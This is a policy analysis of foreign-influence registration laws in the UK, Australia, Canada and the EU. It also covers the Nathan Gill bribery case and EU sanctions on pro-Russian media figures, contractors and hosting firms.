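The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025. Its main tier applies to anyone who makes an arrangement, however informal, with a foreign power that directs them to influence British politics. According to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), the duty to register applies wherever the parties are, so it can cover a foreign website clearly aimed at British voters.

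A direction is an instruction that the recipient has to follow. A polite request can count as a direction if payment depends on complying, but funding alone does not. A state could therefore give a sympathetic commentator an unrestricted grant every year without anyone having to register.

RT might fall outside this tier, because state ownership alone does not make a company a foreign power. A British version of Tenet Media could argue that it had dealt only with a broadcaster. The scheme also covers only attempts to influence an election or referendum, a government decision, a registered party or a member of a UK legislature. Many of Tenet's videos on crime and gender did not obviously target any of these.

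Under the British rule, an article needs no registration if it makes clear that a foreign government directed it, whereas FARA requires both a label and a registration. The British rule encourages labels, which are more useful than registration because readers see them on the article but would have to look for a register.

A stricter "enhanced" tier covers Russia and Iran and applies to almost any activity they direct in the UK, political or not. It also covers bodies that those states control, but only those that ministers have specified. The maximum sentence is two years in prison under the main tier and five under the enhanced one, according to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025).

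The first firms on the register were run by two former British ambassadors and a former Conservative chief of staff (The Guardian, *Firms run by former diplomats and ex-Tory chief first to appear*, 2025). The minister Dan Jarvis said there were 11 public registrations by 5 March 2026 (Jarvis, in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, 2026). Enhanced-tier registrations stay secret unless they concern political influence, and he would not say how many there were.

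When a member of parliament asked in April about prosecutions, Jarvis gave no figure and pointed to an annual report due after 30 June. Eleven entries could mean that few people have such arrangements, or that most people who have them have not registered. People who were already working openly are the most likely to register, so the count is poor evidence of how much covert influence exists.

### Australia, Canada and the EU's proposal

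Australia has had a register since December 2018, and the most serious failures to register carry a maximum sentence of five years. Legislators had narrowed the original bill because its scope was close to FARA's. Six years after the scheme was created, the committee that had recommended narrowing the bill noted "with concern" how few people had registered and how little the scheme had been enforced (Parliament of Australia's *Committee comment*).

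The Australian scheme has still helped at least one investigation. Simeon Boikov's registration gave CNN's reporters a public record linking him to Russia, although it did not mention the alleged $100 payment for the fake Haitian voter video.

Canada's register opened on 4 August 2026 and has a wider test than Britain's. According to Fasken's *Canada's Foreign Influence Registry* (2026), people must register within 14 days if they act under the direction of a foreign principal or "in association with" one, even if nobody pays them. State-owned businesses count as foreign principals, so RT would find this law harder to avoid than Britain's. But the activity must concern Canadian politics or government, so the law would not cover most of Tenet's work, even though the company's founders were Canadian.

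Canada can impose an administrative fine of up to C$1 million per violation without a criminal trial, according to McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*. American reformers have complained that the United States lacks such a penalty. A criminal conviction in Canada can bring a fine of up to C$5 million, five years in prison or both. People who took reasonable care to comply have a defence against the criminal charge but not against the administrative fine.

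In mid-September 2026, the Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* had 11 entries and no published violations. Three were from LNG Canada, a gas company, and two were from the honorary consuls of Denmark and South Korea. The Canada Files, a media outlet, made two entries for past work with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Charles Burton made one for his work with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation. None of the 11 entries named Russia. More entries could still follow, because people with older arrangements had until 3 October to register.

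Canada's test is wide enough to cover activity that few people would call covert. The Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance* page says that even a published media interview with a foreign principal may need registering. The wide test makes it harder to avoid registration through a loosely worded contract, but it also burdens academics and journalists who have nothing to hide.

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive that would require people who lobby or campaign for governments outside the EU to register in a member state. The proposal allows only administrative fines, capped at 1% of a company's worldwide turnover. Low fines reduce the danger to small organisations, but they would matter little to a state prepared to spend $10 million on a company like Tenet. Each member state would have to write the directive into its own law before anyone had to comply.

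### The messages on Nathan Gill's phone

Nathan Gill sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2020 and briefly led the Reform UK party in Wales in 2021. That September, police stopped him at Manchester Airport on his way to Moscow and took his phone. It contained WhatsApp messages from Oleg Voloshyn, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician who acted as the intermediary.

Voloshyn and Gill sometimes referred to money as "Xmas gifts" and "postcards", but later discussed sums such as "5k" openly, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Former MEP jailed after accepting bribes to make pro-Russian statements* (2025). Detectives compared Voloshyn's scripts with Gill's public statements and found that some matched almost word for word.

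The judge in the Central Criminal Court's *R v Nathan Gill* (2025) noted that the evidence came almost entirely from Gill's own phone. But evidence from the FBI allowed British police to establish that Voloshyn had sent the messages. Voloshyn told the BBC that FBI investigators had examined his phone at a Washington airport in July 2021, two months before police stopped Gill (BBC News' *How WhatsApp messages revealed ex-Reform politician's pro-Russian bribes*). That examination may have produced the FBI's evidence, though the police account does not identify its source.

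The eight charges covered about seven months:

| Date | What Gill did or agreed to do | Money in the judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Read out a parliamentary speech written by Voloshyn | Payment, amount not given |
| February 2019 | Gave an interview to the Ukrainian channel 112 and recruited four other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to do the same | €5,000 promised |
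| March 2019 | Used Voloshyn's script in a debate and arranged comments from five MEPs | €5,000 and $2,000 received on 3 April |
| May 2019 | Criticised Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on television | €2,000 offered |
| May and June 2019 | Helped the Ukrainian politician Viktor Medvedchuk present a "peace plan" at the European Parliament | €4,000 on its way, and $13,000 still owed |
| July 2019 | Agreed to arrange friendly comments and submitted a written question about an attack on 112 | "Compensation", amount not given |

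These amounts cannot simply be added up, because some were promises and some may refer to the same debt. Gill also received $5,000 and €5,000 in Kyiv in December 2020, after he had left the European Parliament. Newsday reported that police put the total at about £40,000. Police had to estimate the cash, although Gill's messages named the payer. In the Tenet case, bank statements recorded every wire but did not reveal who the payer was.

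As far as the court knew, most of the MEPs who spoke took no money. There was no evidence that those Gill recruited knew about the payments. Voloshyn had supplied their lines too, but a search of their bank accounts would have found no payments. James Wells, who attended the event with Medvedchuk, told the BBC that he left after about half an hour because he didn't know why he was there.

### Why bribery law worked

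Gill pleaded guilty under section 2 of the Bribery Act 2010, which covers agreeing to take money in return for performing a duty improperly. The charges concerned his agreement to take the money, so prosecutors did not have to prove that his statements were false, that he did not believe them or that a foreign state had paid for them.

The evidence of Russian state involvement was weaker than the evidence of payment. The judge named Medvedchuk, a close friend of Vladimir Putin, as the ultimate source of the requests and the money. The US government had called Voloshyn a "pawn" of the FSB, Russia's security service, but he told the BBC that nobody in Moscow had asked for anything or received reports about Gill.

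The case therefore proves three of the four claims in an accusation of working for a foreign state: somebody paid Gill, the payer directed the content, and Gill knew whom he was pleasing. After one speech he wrote that "V should be pleased". The fourth claim, that the Russian state had a direct role, is plausible but rests on Medvedchuk's connections.

Britain had no foreign influence register in 2019, and the main tier of today's scheme would probably not have applied to Gill. The scheme treats only governing parties as foreign powers, and Medvedchuk's party was in opposition in Ukraine. It also covers only activity in the UK that aims to influence British politics, while Gill spoke about Ukraine in the European Parliament and on Ukrainian television. Even if Russia were proven to have directed him, he would still have spoken outside the UK.

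The judge thought the offences deserved at least 16 years. She took off two for mitigation and delay, then a quarter of the remaining 14 for the guilty pleas, which left ten and a half years. The defendant can apply for release on licence halfway through. Prosecutors have also authorised a conspiracy charge against Voloshyn, but British police have never arrested him.

5KBW's *Ex-Reform MEP sentenced for bribery offences* (2025) describes the ex-Reform MEP's case as the first prosecution of a British politician under bribery legislation, and lists overseas evidence and parliamentary immunity among the difficulties. More than four years passed between the seizure of a phone and the sentence.

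Bribery law would be much harder to use against an independent commentator than against a politician. A politician has a public duty to exercise independent judgement, and breaches that duty by selling it. A podcaster who accepts a sponsor usually owes the audience no comparable legal duty. An employed journalist who secretly took money to slant a report would be easier to prosecute than a podcaster, because the employer could reasonably expect good faith.

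*The Rycroft Review* (Rycroft, 2026), a government-commissioned study of foreign money in British politics, cites Gill's case and recommends making crimes under the main party-funding law easier to prosecute. It would be enough that offenders had "reasonable cause to suspect" they were breaking the law. This would make it riskier to accept a donation without asking where it came from, but it would not make a podcaster's sponsorship deal count as a political donation.

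### Voice of Europe

Governments used sanctions in another case involving Medvedchuk. On 27 March 2024, the Czech government froze the assets of Voice of Europe, a news site run from Prague, and put Medvedchuk and his associate Artem Marchevskyi on its national sanctions list. It accused them of running a Russian influence operation through the site. Czech and German newspapers reported that the network had also paid politicians in several European countries. The politicians they named denied taking money.

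The Czech case relied on work by the country's counter-intelligence service, BIS, which did not publish its evidence. An intelligence service can use an intercepted call or an informant without revealing either in a trial, but outsiders then have to take the most important facts on trust. The listing also did not prove that any particular politician had accepted a payment.

The EU added the company and both men to its own list two months later. An EU listing freezes assets, bars individuals from entering the EU and forbids people and companies there from providing the target with money or other resources. The EU also publishes a short statement of reasons, which makes the listing a form of public attribution. These statements have no confidence levels, so a reader can't tell whether the evidence was overwhelming or just sufficient.

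### Listing commentators

In October 2024, the EU created a sanctions regime against Russia's "destabilising activities" abroad, which include information manipulation. In May 2025 it used the regime to sanction Alina Lipp and Thomas Röper, German bloggers who publish pro-Russian material. It also sanctioned Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist in Berlin, and his media company, saying the company had close financial and organisational ties to Russian state propaganda bodies. Doğru rejects the accusation.

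The EU can sanction commentators without alleging that anyone paid them. In December 2025, it sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, saying he acted as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. It cited his appearances on pro-Russian programmes and his claim that Ukraine had provoked its own invasion to join NATO. The EU did not allege that he was paid, so his listing does not by itself show covert sponsorship.

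The most serious objection to using sanctions against speakers is that the EU can impose them without proving an agreement, a payment or an instruction, which a criminal court would have required before punishing Baud. A resident of the EU can lose access to a bank account mainly because of what he said and where he said it, and then has to go to court to get it back.

### What the courts require

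People on the list can ask the EU's General Court to remove them. The Council, which represents the member states, must have a sufficiently solid factual basis for a listing, but it does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and one well-supported reason can be enough. Special rules allow the judges to see confidential material, though the Council often relies on press articles and other public sources.

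The Council still has to support its listings with evidence. In April 2025 the court ruled for a Russian businessman and his wife because the Council had not produced enough evidence that they met the listing criteria, the trade publication WorldECR (2025) reported. Even a person who wins may stay on the list. In April 2026 the court annulled the 2024 listing of Viktor Shevtsov, a Belarusian businessman, but the Council had already renewed it until February 2027 in a decision the court did not examine (Reform.news, *EU Court Annuls Sanctions Against Belarusian Businessman Viktor Shevtsov*, 2026).

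Delay also favours the Council. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) announced in September that the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich had lost his third challenge. The last extension in dispute had already ended in March.

Those cases concerned wealthy businessmen, but courts have also upheld sanctions on media figures. In 2017, the General Court rejected a challenge by Dmitry Kiselyov, a Russian television presenter whom Putin had appointed to run a state news agency. In January 2024, the High Court in London rejected a challenge by Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who had made pro-Russian films in occupied Ukraine. British ministers needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that he met the criteria for sanctions.

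The rulings are good evidence that freedom of expression does not automatically defeat a sanctions listing. But both men were unusually close to the Russian state's war effort, so the rulings are weaker evidence of how courts would treat a commentator whose main link to Russia is agreement with it.

### A contractor with no speaker to charge

If a Moscow company runs 500 synthetic personas for a ministry and pays no commentators, nobody can be charged with bribery, because no official has sold a vote or a speech. The British register could apply in principle, since it covers activity carried out "with or through someone else" and aimed at the UK from abroad. But prosecutors would need proof of the ministry's instructions and a way to bring the company's managers to court.

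Authorities can impose sanctions without an arrest, even when no local speaker is involved. The EU listed the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, in July 2023, more than a year before the FBI's affidavit. In December 2025 it listed John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow, for operating the CopyCop network, whose AI-written news sites need few human contributors. Investigators had already published server and domain records linking him to the network, so the case did not depend entirely on secret intelligence.

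The EU can also sanction a contractor's suppliers. In May 2025 it sanctioned Stark Industries, a web-hosting company that it accused of helping Russian state-backed actors carry out cyberattacks and information manipulation. Recorded Future later found that the company had moved much of its infrastructure to new brands and companies around the time of the sanctions. A contractor can also move its operations to new companies, which is easier if it uses synthetic personas rather than an office full of writers.

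The Social Design Agency kept operating after the EU sanctioned it, and leaked files from the agency run until April 2026, almost three years later. A European asset freeze does little harm to a contractor whose clients, staff and bank accounts are all in Russia. The listing probably has more effect as a warning to hosting companies, advertising platforms and AI providers that might otherwise sell services to the agency.

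Sanctions would be less suitable for a contractor such as the French agency LKM, whose clients are unconfirmed, because the EU's regime for destabilising activities covers only those that serve Russia. But French authorities could search LKM's offices, while they cannot search those of a company in Moscow.

In June 2026, Britain announced powers against organisations, including proxy groups, that carry out hostile activity for foreign states (Home Office, *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations*, 2026). A contractor might count as a proxy, but the government would still have to connect it to a state.
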